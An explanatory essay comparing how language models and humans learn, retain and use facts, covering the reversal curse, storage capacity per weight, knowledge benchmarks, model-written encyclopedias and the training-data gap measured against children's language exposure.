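Reading is a slower way to learn words. *Incidental Word Learning While Reading* (Swanborn and de Glopper, 1999) pooled 20 experiments and estimated that students learn about 15 per cent of the unknown words they come across. If every encounter had the same chance of teaching a word, a reader would know just over half of the words after five encounters with each and 80 per cent after ten. *The Effects of Repetition on Vocabulary Knowledge* (Webb, 2007) tested Japanese learners of English on invented words after one to ten encounters and concluded that learning a word fully may take more than ten.

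These figures may understate how well people learn a plainly stated fact, because readers often have to guess a word's meaning from the story around it, while the sentence about Arqous contains a direct description of the spice. In the closest direct comparison, Han and McClelland's chess ranking, people needed far fewer repetitions than fine-tuned models.

People also forget quickly. In the 1880s, the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus memorised lists of meaningless syllables and measured how much time he saved when he learned them again. He saved 58 per cent after twenty minutes, 34 per cent after a day and 21 per cent after a month. The curve dropped steeply and then flattened, much as OLMo's did. The levels aren't comparable, because Ebbinghaus measured savings in study time and the OLMo curve shows a change in probability. People also generally remember meaningful material much longer than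 meaningless syllables.

People seem to need far fewer encounters than language models to remember a single meaningful fact. They need perhaps one to ten, while the models in these experiments needed from ten to several hundred. People can also usually answer in different words or in another language. The size of the gap is uncertain because tests of human word learning often come soon after the reading. Larger models also gain more from each exposure, and none of the controlled experiments included a model as large as today's leading ones.

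Models are better than people at remembering exact text, mainly in how much of it they remember. People memorize songs, prayers and telephone numbers, usually by repeating them on purpose. Von Arx and Dieudonné's model, which was small by current standards, could sometimes reproduce thousands of passages from books without being trained to recite them.

Models also take in far more facts overall than people do. OLMo could recall about 80 per cent of the English facts in Liu and colleagues' test after 209 billion tokens of training. Needing a hundred exposures matters little for facts that appear thousands of times on the web, but much more for something that appears in only one document, such as a company's new refund policy. An employee may remember that policy after reading it once.

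## Facts that are stored but cannot be used

A model can complete a sentence from its training text perfectly and still fail a question that the sentence answers. The clearest cases are questions that give the end of the sentence and ask for the beginning. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 on statements about invented celebrities, for example that Daphne Barrington directed "A Journey Through Time". The name always came before the description for 30 facts and after it for another 30. Each fact appeared in 30 wordings.

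When GPT-3 was trained on facts with the description before the name, it gave the right name from the description 96.7 per cent of the time, but the right description from the name only 0.1 per cent of the time. When the name came first in training, it scored 50 per cent in the trained direction and zero in reverse, where it gave the correct name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, other training settings and a bigger dataset made no difference. Including some facts in both orders should have taught the model that such statements are reversible, but this didn't help either. Yet models could easily reverse a statement when it was in their context.

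The researchers then tested GPT-4 on real people. It could name celebrities' parents 79 per cent of the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33 per cent of the time. The second question covered only parents whom GPT-4 had already identified, so the gap is wider than it looks. For example, GPT-4 could name Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name her son. This is weaker evidence than the fine-tuning experiment, because outsiders can't check the order in which the names appeared in GPT-4's training text, and people might also struggle to name a celebrity from an obscure parent.

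Some true statements become false when reversed, such as "every eagle is a bird". *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) therefore defines the test by an inverse relation, such as husband and wife, instead of just swapping the two names.

### Why the reverse is missing

In pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, a model predicts each token from the tokens before it. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" makes "Bob" more likely after "Alice's husband", but it doesn't make "Alice" more likely after "Bob's wife", because the model never has to predict "Alice" after seeing "Bob".

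*Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves this for a simplified one-layer transformer. The model's knowledge amounts to a table of scores, with a column for each name it reads and a row for each name it can produce. Training on the sentence about Alice raises the score in her column and Bob's row. A question about Bob's wife uses Bob's column, where Alice and all the other wives have the same score.

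They also found a curious remedy, which is to add statements such as "The name of Alice is Alice". These contain no new information, but they change which table the training arrives at. A cut-down version with only two names shows why:

| | Reads Alice | Reads Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Produces Alice | 1 | ? |
| Produces Bob | 1 | 1 |

The training text determines three of the table's four scores. Under the assumptions of the proof, gradient descent tends towards the table with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of size that tends to be lower when the columns resemble each other. A zero in the fourth cell gives a norm of about 2.24, while a one gives exactly 2, so training tends to fill the cell with a one, which represents the reversed fact. In a pretrained model with a billion weights, the added statements raised success on reversed questions from near zero to 50 per cent. The theory assumes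 that "husband" and "wife" have exactly opposite vectors, which may be part of the reason that the real model answers only half of the reversed questions correctly.

*The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) tested the cause by experiment. The researchers hid parts of each sentence and trained models to restore them, so that a model sometimes had to predict the first name in the sentence from what followed it. On the invented celebrities, a BERT model, which reads text in both directions, then answered 86.4 per cent of the reversed questions. A Gemma 3 model, which reads from left to right, answered 45 per cent after similar training. When the researchers never hid the first name, both scores fell to zero.

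Even the successful models seemed to store the two directions as separate facts. In Gemma, a simple classifier couldn't tell whether a step from one fact led to its reverse or to an unrelated fact. A more complicated link between the two directions might still exist, but the evidence suggests that this training teaches the model a second fact rather than a better understanding of the first.

*Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (Wang and Sun, 2025) suggests a different explanation, that transformers don't represent each concept consistently and mix up the representations of different concepts. The two accounts are compatible, because the statement "The name of Alice is Alice" connects the name the model reads with the name it produces, and a consistent representation would already provide that kind of connection.

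### What remains of the problem in newer models

Larger models and newer training methods haven't removed the failure in controlled tests. In 2026, Coda-Forno and colleagues tested a Gemma 3 model with 4 billion weights, and it still scored close to zero on reversals after ordinary next-token training.

The gap is much smaller for real facts. According to *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), GPT-5 recalled the answers to 82.9 per cent of direct questions and 74 per cent of reverse ones. Web text states many well-known facts in both orders, so a model can learn each direction separately, but this doesn't work for rare facts. *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, 2024) found that the problem persists even after training on trillions of tokens because so many facts are rare. The paper's remedy is to train on every text both forwards and backwards,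 keeping names intact.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, 13 models did no worse on reverse questions than on direct ones when they only had to recognise the right answer. The researchers conclude that the models know the association in both directions and only have trouble recalling it. A simpler explanation may be that the models are still using the direction they learned. If a question asks for a woman's son and offers Tom Cruise as an answer, a model can start from his name and recall his mother.

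Reasoning before answering also narrowed the gap. The model could propose several actors and check each one's mother, again using the direction it knows. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) found that reasoning helps even with simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. Writing more tokens gives the model more computation whatever the tokens contain, and writing down related facts can help it recall the right answer. But if the model invents some of those facts, its answer is more likely to be wrong.

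### Why varied wording helps

Models can also fail on questions that run in the same direction as the training text. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each six-sentence biography gave details such as birth date, university and employer. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers about half the people and tested them on the other half.

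| Biographies in pretraining | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One version | 9.7% |
| One version, sentences in random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, same order | 41% |
| One wording, five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, random order | 96.6% |

The models trained on one version of each biography had memorised it, predicting the first token of each detail correctly more than 99 per cent of the time. More repetition didn't make the knowledge usable. A larger model was trained on each biography 1,350 times and still answered almost no questions about the other half correctly, except some about birth dates.

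To find out why, the researchers trained simple classifiers to read details from the model's internal vectors as it processed a biography. When the model had trained on only one version of each biography, the classifiers identified the employer with about 2 per cent accuracy until the word just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. The model had in effect learned that someone born on this date, in this city, with this degree, works at this company, and a question that gave only the name didn't supply those cues. The birth date was an exception because it always came straight after the name, and the model answered 33 per cent of questions about it correctly. After the model had trained on five reworded and shuffled versions of each biography, the classifiers could read all six details before the biography had mentioned any of them.

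Berglund and colleagues' 30 wordings did not help with reversals because they all kept the same order. Shuffling helped with Allen-Zhu and Li's questions because those still began from the person's name, and shuffling trained the model to go directly from the name to each detail. It gave the model no practice in going from an employer to a name.

The timing of the questions also matters. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed questions about half the people into pretraining, the model correctly answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half, even with only one version of each biography. Varying the biographies of some people also improved answers about others whose biographies appeared in only one version. The many web pages about celebrities may therefore help a model recall facts about obscure people.

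*Facts in Stats* measured a drawback of variety in tiny transformers trained on artificial text. Each of 100 facts, which were pairs of tokens, appeared in between one and nine of ten kinds of context. Facts that appeared in more contexts took longer to learn. But with very little variety, the models sometimes never learned to recall a fact in a new context, however long they trained. When training time was short, a medium amount of variety worked best.

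Most documents exist in only one version, so a developer who wants a model to learn them has to create varied text about them. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) did this with a collection of 1.3 million tokens. A program listed the people, places and other things in the documents, and GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens of new text about how they were connected. Training on this text improved a model's answers 80 per cent as much as letting it consult the documents while answering. Adding more simple rephrasings of the documents soon stopped helping. The successful method produced 350 times as much text as the original collection, so the developer doesn't have to find more documents, but the model still has to train on far more text than a person would read.

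### The same facts in the context

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on a set of statements with putting the same statements in its context. With Berglund and colleagues' statements about celebrities in its context, the model answered nearly all the reversed questions correctly. After fine-tuning on them, it got almost none right, although guessing among the four possible answers would have scored 25 per cent. The fine-tuned model chose the names it had learned to produce in training, whatever the question.

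Models do better with facts in the context because they still have the original statement when the question arrives, and can start from either name. Fine-tuning stores the fact before the question is asked, and strengthens only the predictions that the training text required. This probably also explains why the fine-tuned models in the chess experiment failed on reversed comparisons.

The advantage shrank when the statements used nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the model worse at using them in context. A smaller version of Gemini did worse on some logical inferences when the facts were in context than after fine-tuning on them. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the context because more documents confused the model.

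Fine-tuning did better when the facts supported each other. In an invented set of 110 categories modelled on real animals and objects, the fine-tuned model reversed some statements correctly. For example, if the training text says that eagles have wings, a model can guess that an eagle is a bird without reversing "birds include eagles". Putting the text in the prompt still gave better results overall, but it had hardly any advantage for categories with only one stated fact.

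Lampinen and colleagues then used in-context learning to improve fine-tuning. They had a model read the statements in context and write out rephrasings, reversals and other consequences, which they added to the fine-tuning data. On many of the tests, the model fine-tuned on this data matched or beat the model with the facts in context. This method moves the reasoning from when a question is asked to when the model is trained, but someone has to decide in advance which consequences are worth writing down.

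People and animals often learn things before they have any use for them. In classic experiments, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored food and water in a maze, but later went straight to the food or water when they needed it. Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue in *Latent learning* that models mostly lack this ability when they learn through their weights. One of their models could recite a codebook from memory and could encode a message when the codebook was in its prompt, but it couldn't encode from memory with entries it had never practised using. They see the same problem when facts learned in one language don't carry over to another.

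They propose saving past experiences and putting the relevant ones back into the context, much as a person remembers a particular event. With retrieval, new models handled reversals and codebooks very well. The improvement was smaller in a maze task, where the model had to reach objects it had often passed but never had as a goal. Retrieval also required training on documents that contained both a statement and its reversal. Without them, success on reversals was only about 12 per cent.

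The researchers made retrieval easy by guaranteeing that the model received at least one relevant experience, but a real system has to find one itself. That may be easy when someone asks about Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son, because a search for her name will find the sentence about Tom Cruise. It is harder when the question shares no words with the stored text.

### Keeping what the context taught

A model can flexibly use a fact in its context, but loses the fact when the session ends. Training makes the fact last, but it usually takes many exposures and stores the fact in a form that depends on how the text presented it. People also have both kinds of memory. Lampinen and colleagues draw on an influential theory that the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences and the neocortex gradually absorbs them as the brain replays them.

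Notes and memory files give a model part of this. The software around the model saves text at the end of one session and puts it into the context of another. The weights don't change, but the model can reverse a saved statement or combine it with others, as it could when it first read the statement. This can fail if the model leaves something out of its notes or doesn't retrieve the right note later. For example, if a note records a 30-day refund period but omits the exception for sale items, the model may give the wrong answer to a customer who bought a sale item.

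In 2026 tests on ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra did far better with a fuller record of its games than with its own notes. On CL-bench, also in 2026, GPT-5.1's lists of requirements helped only with the task they were written for. Both tests involved a single game or document, so they are only indirect evidence about notes that a model keeps for months.

Training a model during use would put new facts into its weights, but would bring back the problems of fine-tuning. Zucchet and colleagues' small model quickly lost old biographies when it learned new ones, and a model trained on a single conversation would see each fact in very few forms. Lampinen and colleagues' method suggests a partial solution, which is for the system to write varied practice texts from the day's conversations and then train on them.

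This is a lot of work for a short document. *Synthetic continued pretraining* expanded its source text 350-fold, which would turn a 500-token refund policy into 175,000 tokens of practice text. Pasting the policy into the context uses 500 tokens per conversation, so it would take 350 conversations to process as much text. Training also costs more per token than reading, and another model must first write the practice text. Training would be cheaper only if the policy stayed the same for a long time or the company had far more documents than fit in the context.

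## How much a model knows, and across how many fields

A model may need a hundred exposures to store one fact, but it can store a very large number of facts. The limit depends mainly on how many weights the model has. Researchers measure storage in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when yes and no are equally likely.

### Bits per weight

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on random sequences of tokens. These sequences have no grammar or meaning, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them.

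Each sequence had 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048. Choosing among 2,048 equally likely tokens takes 11 bits, so one sequence contains 64 × 11 = 704 bits. The amount a model has stored is

bits stored = bits in the data - bits needed to write out the data with the model's help.

If a model has memorized a sequence, it gives each correct token a probability close to one, so the last term is almost zero. If the model has learned nothing, the two terms on the right are equal and the result is zero.

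The researchers gave each model larger and larger datasets until the number of stored bits stopped rising. This maximum was roughly proportional to the number of weights, at about 3.6 bits per weight. A model with 6.86 million weights stored about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 of the random sequences. Recording each weight with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models did not use most of the added precision to store data.

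Allen-Zhu and Li had found about 2 bits per weight using facts about invented people. The higher figure from Morris and colleagues may still be too low. *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* (2026) argues that they tried too few training settings and trained too briefly to fill their models on the larger datasets. Their own results show signs of this. One model stored about 20% less on the second-largest dataset than on smaller ones, and almost 50% less on the largest. Morris and colleagues expected longer training to raise both numbers.

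At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with a trillion weights could store 3.6 trillion bits, or 450 gigabytes. This is a long extrapolation, because such a model would be 50,000 times as large as the largest one in the capacity test, which had 20 million weights. Morris and colleagues also trained models with up to 1.5 billion weights, but only to test how well one can tell whether a text was in the training data.

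### How much people remember

The best-known estimate of how much people remember is about a billion bits for a normal adult. The psychologist Thomas Landauer arrived at it in *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), using measured rates of learning and forgetting, among other methods.

He drew on experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. Many of the tests were true-or-false or multiple-choice, so even a vague memory could help. Some experiments also tested people who had not seen the material, which showed how much could be guessed. Merkle (1988), in *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?*, reports that people retained close to two bits a second, whatever the material. At that rate, someone awake for 16 hours a day would gain almost 3 billion bits in 70 years, not counting later forgetting. Merkle thinks the estimate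 is probably accurate only to within a factor of ten. It also leaves out skills such as riding a bicycle.

The figure of 3.6 trillion bits for a trillion-weight model is the most its weights could hold, while Landauer's figure of a billion bits for a person is an estimate of what people showed they had kept. The ratio between them therefore doesn't show that the model has 3,600 times a person's memory. Landauer drew the same distinction in the title of a follow-up, *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (1988).

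The brain compares favourably with language models on storage capacity. Mollica and Piantadosi (2019), in *Humans store about 1.5 megabytes of information during language acquisition*, cite an upper bound on the brain's capacity of 10 trillion bits, based on the number of synapses, the connections between brain cells. Scientific American's *New Estimate Boosts the Human Brain's Memory Capacity 10-Fold* reports a much higher estimate of about a quadrillion bytes from the Salk Institute.

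| What the estimate covers | Bits |
|---|---|
| What an adult has learned about English | 12.5 million |
| What a person remembers (Landauer) | About 1 billion |
| Capacity of a trillion weights, extrapolated | 3.6 trillion |
| Capacity of the brain, from the number of synapses | Up to 10 trillion |
| Capacity of the brain, Salk Institute | About 8,000 trillion |

Landauer speculated that people can retrieve facts flexibly because the brain has far more capacity than its memories need. Models have much less spare capacity if they fill their weights, but nobody has shown that this is why they fail on reversed questions.

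The first row of the table is Mollica and Piantadosi's own estimate. They assume an adult knows 40,000 words and idioms and that each meaning has a position in a space with 300 dimensions. At one bit per dimension, the meanings take up 12 million bits. The sounds of the words add 400,000 bits, their frequencies 80,000 and grammar only about 700. The total could be anywhere from 0.8 million to 41 million bits, mainly because nobody knows how to count the information in a meaning.

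At 3.6 bits per weight, a network with 3.5 million weights could store all of this, yet nobody would expect such a small network to use English as well as an adult. So the number of bits stored is a poor measure of knowledge. A model could use all its weights to store random tokens, which would give it no knowledge. Some of a person's billion bits might likewise be pictures that they would only just recognise.

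Counting facts is more informative than counting bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about a trillion weights, and 100 passes through the data, to memorize every fact in Wikidata, a large public database. No person could learn close to that many facts.

### One expert, one field

Exams test whether a model can use some of the knowledge it has stored. MMLU, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in 2020, has multiple-choice questions with four options in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and history. GPT-3 scored 44 per cent. Leading models now score above 90 per cent, so the test hardly distinguishes them any more.

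Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that experts would score about 90 per cent by combining the results of strong candidates in separate exams. No single person achieved that score in all 57 subjects. Online workers without special training scored about 35 per cent.

GPQA, a 2023 test by Rein and colleagues, better shows how experts do outside their field. It has 448 difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. People with, or working towards, a doctorate in the relevant field answered 65 per cent correctly. Similarly qualified people from other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, even though they could search the web and spent more than half an hour per question on average. A chemist who scored 65 per cent in chemistry and 34 per cent in the other two subjects would average 44 per cent on a test divided equally among the three.

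Developers usually report results on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that experts got right and most outsiders got wrong. The original experts scored about 81 per cent on it and the outsiders about 22, but the gap is partly artificial because both groups' answers determined which questions were included. New experts whom OpenAI recruited in 2024 scored 69.7 per cent. Google reported 94.3 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026.

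Humanity's Last Exam, which Phan and colleagues released in 2025, is much broader. Nearly a thousand specialists contributed to its 2,500 questions, which cover more than a hundred subjects. The organisers rejected questions that leading models could already answer, which partly explains why the first scores were below 10 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 44.4 per cent without search or other tools, and developers have released stronger models since. There is no human score for the whole exam, but a specialist would presumably do badly outside a few subjects.

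Some of its official answers may also be wrong. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse found published evidence against about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology answers it checked. The section "Whether evaluators can keep up" discusses how hard it is to check answers at this level.

Models have a clear advantage over people in breadth of knowledge. Comparisons with "human experts" can hide this, because each expert is tested in one field while the same model is tested in all of them. Models compare less well with a specialist within a single field, because the specialist also knows about unpublished methods, failed experiments and how particular instruments behave, which exams seldom cover.

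### When a wrong answer counts against the model

Multiple-choice questions let a model recognise an answer it might not have recalled, and there is usually no penalty for guessing. SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 short factual questions that Google researchers released in 2025, has no answer options. Its score combines the share of all questions that a model answers correctly with the model's accuracy on those it attempts. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score at the time, 55.6 out of 100.

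AA-Omniscience, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, penalizes errors more directly:

score = percentage correct - percentage wrong

The test does not penalise a model for declining to answer. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro answered slightly more than half of the questions correctly, but it gave wrong answers to 88 per cent of the others instead of declining to answer, so it scored only 13. Three months later, Gemini 3.1 Pro did not answer many more questions correctly, but it scored 30, mainly because it guessed less often.

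*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) applies a stricter rule to rarely mentioned facts that have several verified accounts. The model gets full credit only if it gives all of them. Giving only some counts as partial recall, and any incorrect answer makes the whole response a failure.

### An encyclopedia written from memory

An exam covers only what its writers thought to ask. *LLMpedia* (Saeed and Razniewski, 2026) let models choose the subjects. Without search, GPT-5-mini wrote an encyclopedia article about the American engineer Vannevar Bush and marked links to related subjects. It then wrote articles about those subjects and kept following links until it had produced about a million articles. A Llama and a DeepSeek model each wrote about 120,000.

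The first 120,000 articles by GPT-5-mini averaged 885 words. If the rest were as long, reading them all at Brysbaert's rate of 238 words a minute would take about seven years without stopping.

The researchers had another model extract up to ten claims from each article in a sample and check them against evidence it had looked up separately. In a random sample of 1,000 articles by GPT-5-mini, Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. Wikipedia supported 68.4 per cent of the claims about those subjects, contradicted 1.2 per cent and did not settle the other 30.5 per cent.

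Saeed and Razniewski point out that leading models score more than 21 points above 68.4 per cent on MMLU. The two figures aren't really comparable, because MMLU offers four possible answers to each question and the audit gives no credit for a true statement missing from Wikipedia. In one article, about the annual meeting of a society for language researchers, Wikipedia supported four of the ten claims. Other websites confirmed five of the remaining six.

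GPT-5-mini may also have been wrong more than about 1 per cent of the time. Saeed and Razniewski attribute the gap to Wikipedia's limited coverage rather than to invention by the model. They are more cautious in *LLMPEDIA* (2026), their September paper about the public website, where they accept that they can't tell obscure knowledge from plausible invention on the evidence they have.

The same uncertainty affects their results for more distant subjects. Wikipedia supported 94 per cent of claims about subjects one link from Vannevar Bush, but only 56 per cent at six links. It contradicted no more than 2 per cent at either distance. Saeed and Razniewski take this as evidence that the model doesn't invent more when it writes about obscure subjects. But Wikipedia has less text about obscure subjects that an invented detail could contradict, so the share of contradicted claims could stay low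 even if the model invented more.

Wikipedia had no article on 433 of the 1,000 subjects. The researchers found usable evidence about 311 of these on selected websites, which supported 57.6 per cent of the model's claims about them. The same websites supported only 56.5 per cent of claims in the full random sample, which included subjects that Wikipedia covers. The 57.6 per cent figure therefore doesn't show that the model knew less about subjects without a Wikipedia article, because the websites probably contain less detail than Wikipedia.

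The verdicts came from GPT-4.1 nano, a small model. A person checked 129 of them and agreed with 88 to 94 per cent of those in the "supported" and "insufficient evidence" groups. If even 3 per cent of the claims marked as supported were false, the overall share of false claims would rise from 1.2 to about 3.3 per cent.

Only 7.3 per cent of the subjects in the three models' first 120,000 articles appeared in all three collections. Saeed and Razniewski attribute this small overlap to differences in knowledge, but a model may contain facts about a subject it didn't write about. Different links in the first few articles can also lead to very different collections.

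### Whose knowledge it is

A model can cover many subjects and still repeat the same few points about each. Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, measured this in 27 models. They asked about 155 topics in 200 ways, such as requesting an essay, and extracted 70 million claims from the answers. They then grouped claims that meant the same thing.

The measure of diversity gives the number of equally common claims that would produce the same variety. If a model makes two claims equally often, its diversity is 2. If it makes one of them 90 per cent of the time and the other 10 per cent, its diversity is only about 1.4.

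Diversity has increased over the past three years in most of the model families. GPT-5 had the highest average, at 2,621, but the top 40 pages of a Google search reached 3,110, 18.7 per cent more. Giving models search results to read increased their diversity. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, and Wright and colleagues suspect this is because they memorize more and therefore give more similar answers to questions about the same topic.

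Accuracy didn't affect these scores, so an invented claim could increase diversity as much as a true one. A small model might score well partly because it makes more varied mistakes. The comparison with search is more convincing, though web pages also contain errors.

The researchers compared the models' claims about national topics in eight countries with the English and local-language versions of Wikipedia. The models reflected the English version more for five countries and did not clearly favour the local version for any. The questions were in English, and every topic had a reasonably good English Wikipedia article, which may have increased the difference. The result also fits the earlier evidence that facts learned in one language carry over poorly to another.

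### From many facts to a new idea

In 2023, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, why models hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery, given that they had absorbed much of what people had written. We would expect a doctor who had memorized the whole medical literature to notice a few new treatments.

In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed one such connection. One group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood, and another described blood abnormalities in people with Raynaud's syndrome, which restricts circulation in the fingers. The two groups hardly cited each other. Swanson proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a later trial gave the idea some support.

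Training wouldn't necessarily lead a model to the same idea. It can learn to predict the papers on fish oil and the papers on Raynaud's without ever considering the two together. As the earlier experiments showed, models combine facts much more easily when both are in the context. But someone must already suspect a link, or search for one, to put them there.

In *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), Gwern suggested automating the search. A program would repeatedly pick two facts, ask a model for an interesting connection between them and have another model judge the result. This is difficult because a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Almost all of these would be worthless, so the method depends on a good judge.

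Results on BrainBench, a test Luo and colleagues published in 2024, are evidence that models can combine findings within a field. Each question gives two versions of a neuroscience abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result that still reads well. The models chose the real version 81.4 per cent of the time, while 171 human experts averaged 63.4 per cent. The models did much worse without the background and methods, so they weren't relying only on the wording of the result. The researchers also found no sign that the models had memorized the abstracts.

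Predicting a result is easier than proposing a worthwhile experiment. Researchers had already chosen each study's question and method, and the models only had to pick between two outcomes. Their success may also come from familiarity with the usual pattern of results in neuroscience rather than from an insight that links distant fields.

Cases in mathematics are clearer because people can check a proof. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, replied that the model had found existing solutions he didn't know about. This was a good use of breadth, but the model had searched the literature rather than discovered anything new. In January 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao reported that AI had solved another of the problems more or less on its own, with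 no earlier solution known at the time. Patel's statement that models had discovered nothing is therefore out of date, although one solved problem doesn't show that the AI succeeded because it knew many fields.

A model's contribution is harder to judge in laboratory science. Reuters reported in September 2026 that, according to Anthropic, Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. But a group in Copenhagen said in the New York Times that it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, some of the important knowledge may have come from the prompt rather than from Claude's training. A record of everything the scientists gave Claude would help settle the question.

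## How much data the advantage costs

Language models learn quickly from a prompt only after training on far more text than anyone could read. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks this makes them slow learners overall. In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), he estimates that a person hears and sees about 2,000 words an hour, or about 200 million by adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. He calls the difference "close to a million fold".

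Patel's arithmetic for the human figure holds up. Someone awake for 16 hours a day has been awake for about 105,000 hours by age 18, which makes 210 million words at his rate. His ratio is less exact, because 10 trillion tokens is 50,000 times 200 million, 100 trillion is 500,000 times, and it takes 200 trillion to reach a million times. Tokens are also shorter than words on average, which lowers all these ratios by about a quarter. The amount of training data is the bigger uncertainty, because Patel cites no source for it and many companies keep it secret.

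### A lifetime of words

*Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a range for how many words people hear and read. At the upper end, a child hears about a million words a month, and a keen reader later adds about 10 million a year. Children who grow up around little speech hear about a tenth as much. The table divides three amounts of training data by these estimates, counting each token as one word.

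| Person | Words so far | GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) | 10 trillion tokens | 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-year-old, little speech | 6 million | 50,000 | 1.7 million | 17 million |
| Five-year-old, much speech | 60 million | 5,000 | 170,000 | 1.7 million |
| Twenty-year-old, little speech, no reading | 30 million | 10,000 | 330,000 | 3.3 million |
| Patel's adult | 200 million | 1,500 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
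| Twenty-year-old, much speech and reading | 400 million | 750 | 25,000 | 250,000 |

Frank estimated the data gap at 1,000 to 100,000 times. The largest training set he mentioned had 3.6 trillion tokens, so the gap has grown since then mostly because training sets are bigger.

Which row to use depends on the ability being compared. A five-year-old speaks fluently but can't answer questions about contract law, so the first two rows apply only to learning to talk. Even the last row is an unfair comparison for the models, because part of their extra text gives them knowledge of far more fields than any one reader has. Nobody has measured how much text a model would need to learn only what one well-read adult knows.

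In August 2026 several outlets reported that babies still learn language better than AI. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) took the story from MIT Technology Review's *Kids outlearn AI*, a feature based on interviews with researchers, not a new study. Frank, one of those interviewed, said that toddlers start producing sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words. That is 10 to 30 months of speech at his upper rate from 2023, so the story repeats his earlier estimate more than it confirms it. He added that GPT-2, the predecessor of GPT-3, would be a "nonsense generator" after training on 30 million words.

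### What models learn from a child's share

The BabyLM Challenge shows how true that remark is. Since 2023, its organisers have invited researchers to train models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a smaller track. At a million words a month, 100 million words is a little over eight years of speech.

The main test, BLiMP, has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs. The sentences in a pair differ in one point of grammar, and a model passes if it gives the correct one a higher probability. Guessing would score 50 per cent. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) gives the best scores as 81 per cent after 10 million words and 86 per cent after 100 million. GPT-BERT, which learns by predicting the next token and by filling in hidden ones, achieved both. Individual people score about 90 per cent, and their combined judgements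 score 96 per cent.

Plain GPT-2 scores 65 per cent after 10 million words and 75 per cent after 100 million, according to *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026). By then it has learned some grammar, though it may well write nonsense.

Rarer constructions are much harder for these models. To turn "the dog that is barking can swim" into a question, a speaker has to move "can", the verb of the main clause, rather than "is", which comes first. Bazin and colleagues report that small models barely do better than chance at forming questions, and that increasing their training data from 10 to 50 million words doesn't help. Children process grammar much like adults by the age of five, after hearing about 50 million words.

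The models are also trained on the same text several times. Under the current rules, entries in the smaller track, including *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), may go through a 10-million-word collection up to ten times, for a total of 100 million words. The larger track also allows ten passes. Organisers of the early rounds argued that people can go back over what they remember hearing. Bazin and colleagues object that the organisers gave no evidence for this, and that a child hears each sentence only once. If repeated text counts as data, the 86 per cent score may have taken closer to a billion words than 100 million.

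Wilcox and other organisers (2025) concluded that models can learn robust grammar from a human-scale amount of text, though not yet in the way children do. Bazin and colleagues reviewed a range of grammar tests and are less impressed, because the models fall short of people on every one. The two groups disagree mainly about what standard the models should meet. Some BabyLM entries do about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion weights, so basic grammar can't require most of the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training.

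Large amounts of training text seem to matter more for other abilities. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models scored below 60 per cent on a test of everyday knowledge where guessing gives 50. The organisers had also hoped to replace fine-tuning with prompts in some tests, but found that models trained on so little text couldn't reliably learn in context. They cite Olsson and colleagues' finding that induction heads appear only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, roughly 12 to 25 times Patel's figure for the words in a human lifetime. That finding is for ordinary text, whereas the tiny transformers in the picture experiment acquired a similar mechanism from data designed to require it, so better-chosen text might reduce the amount needed.

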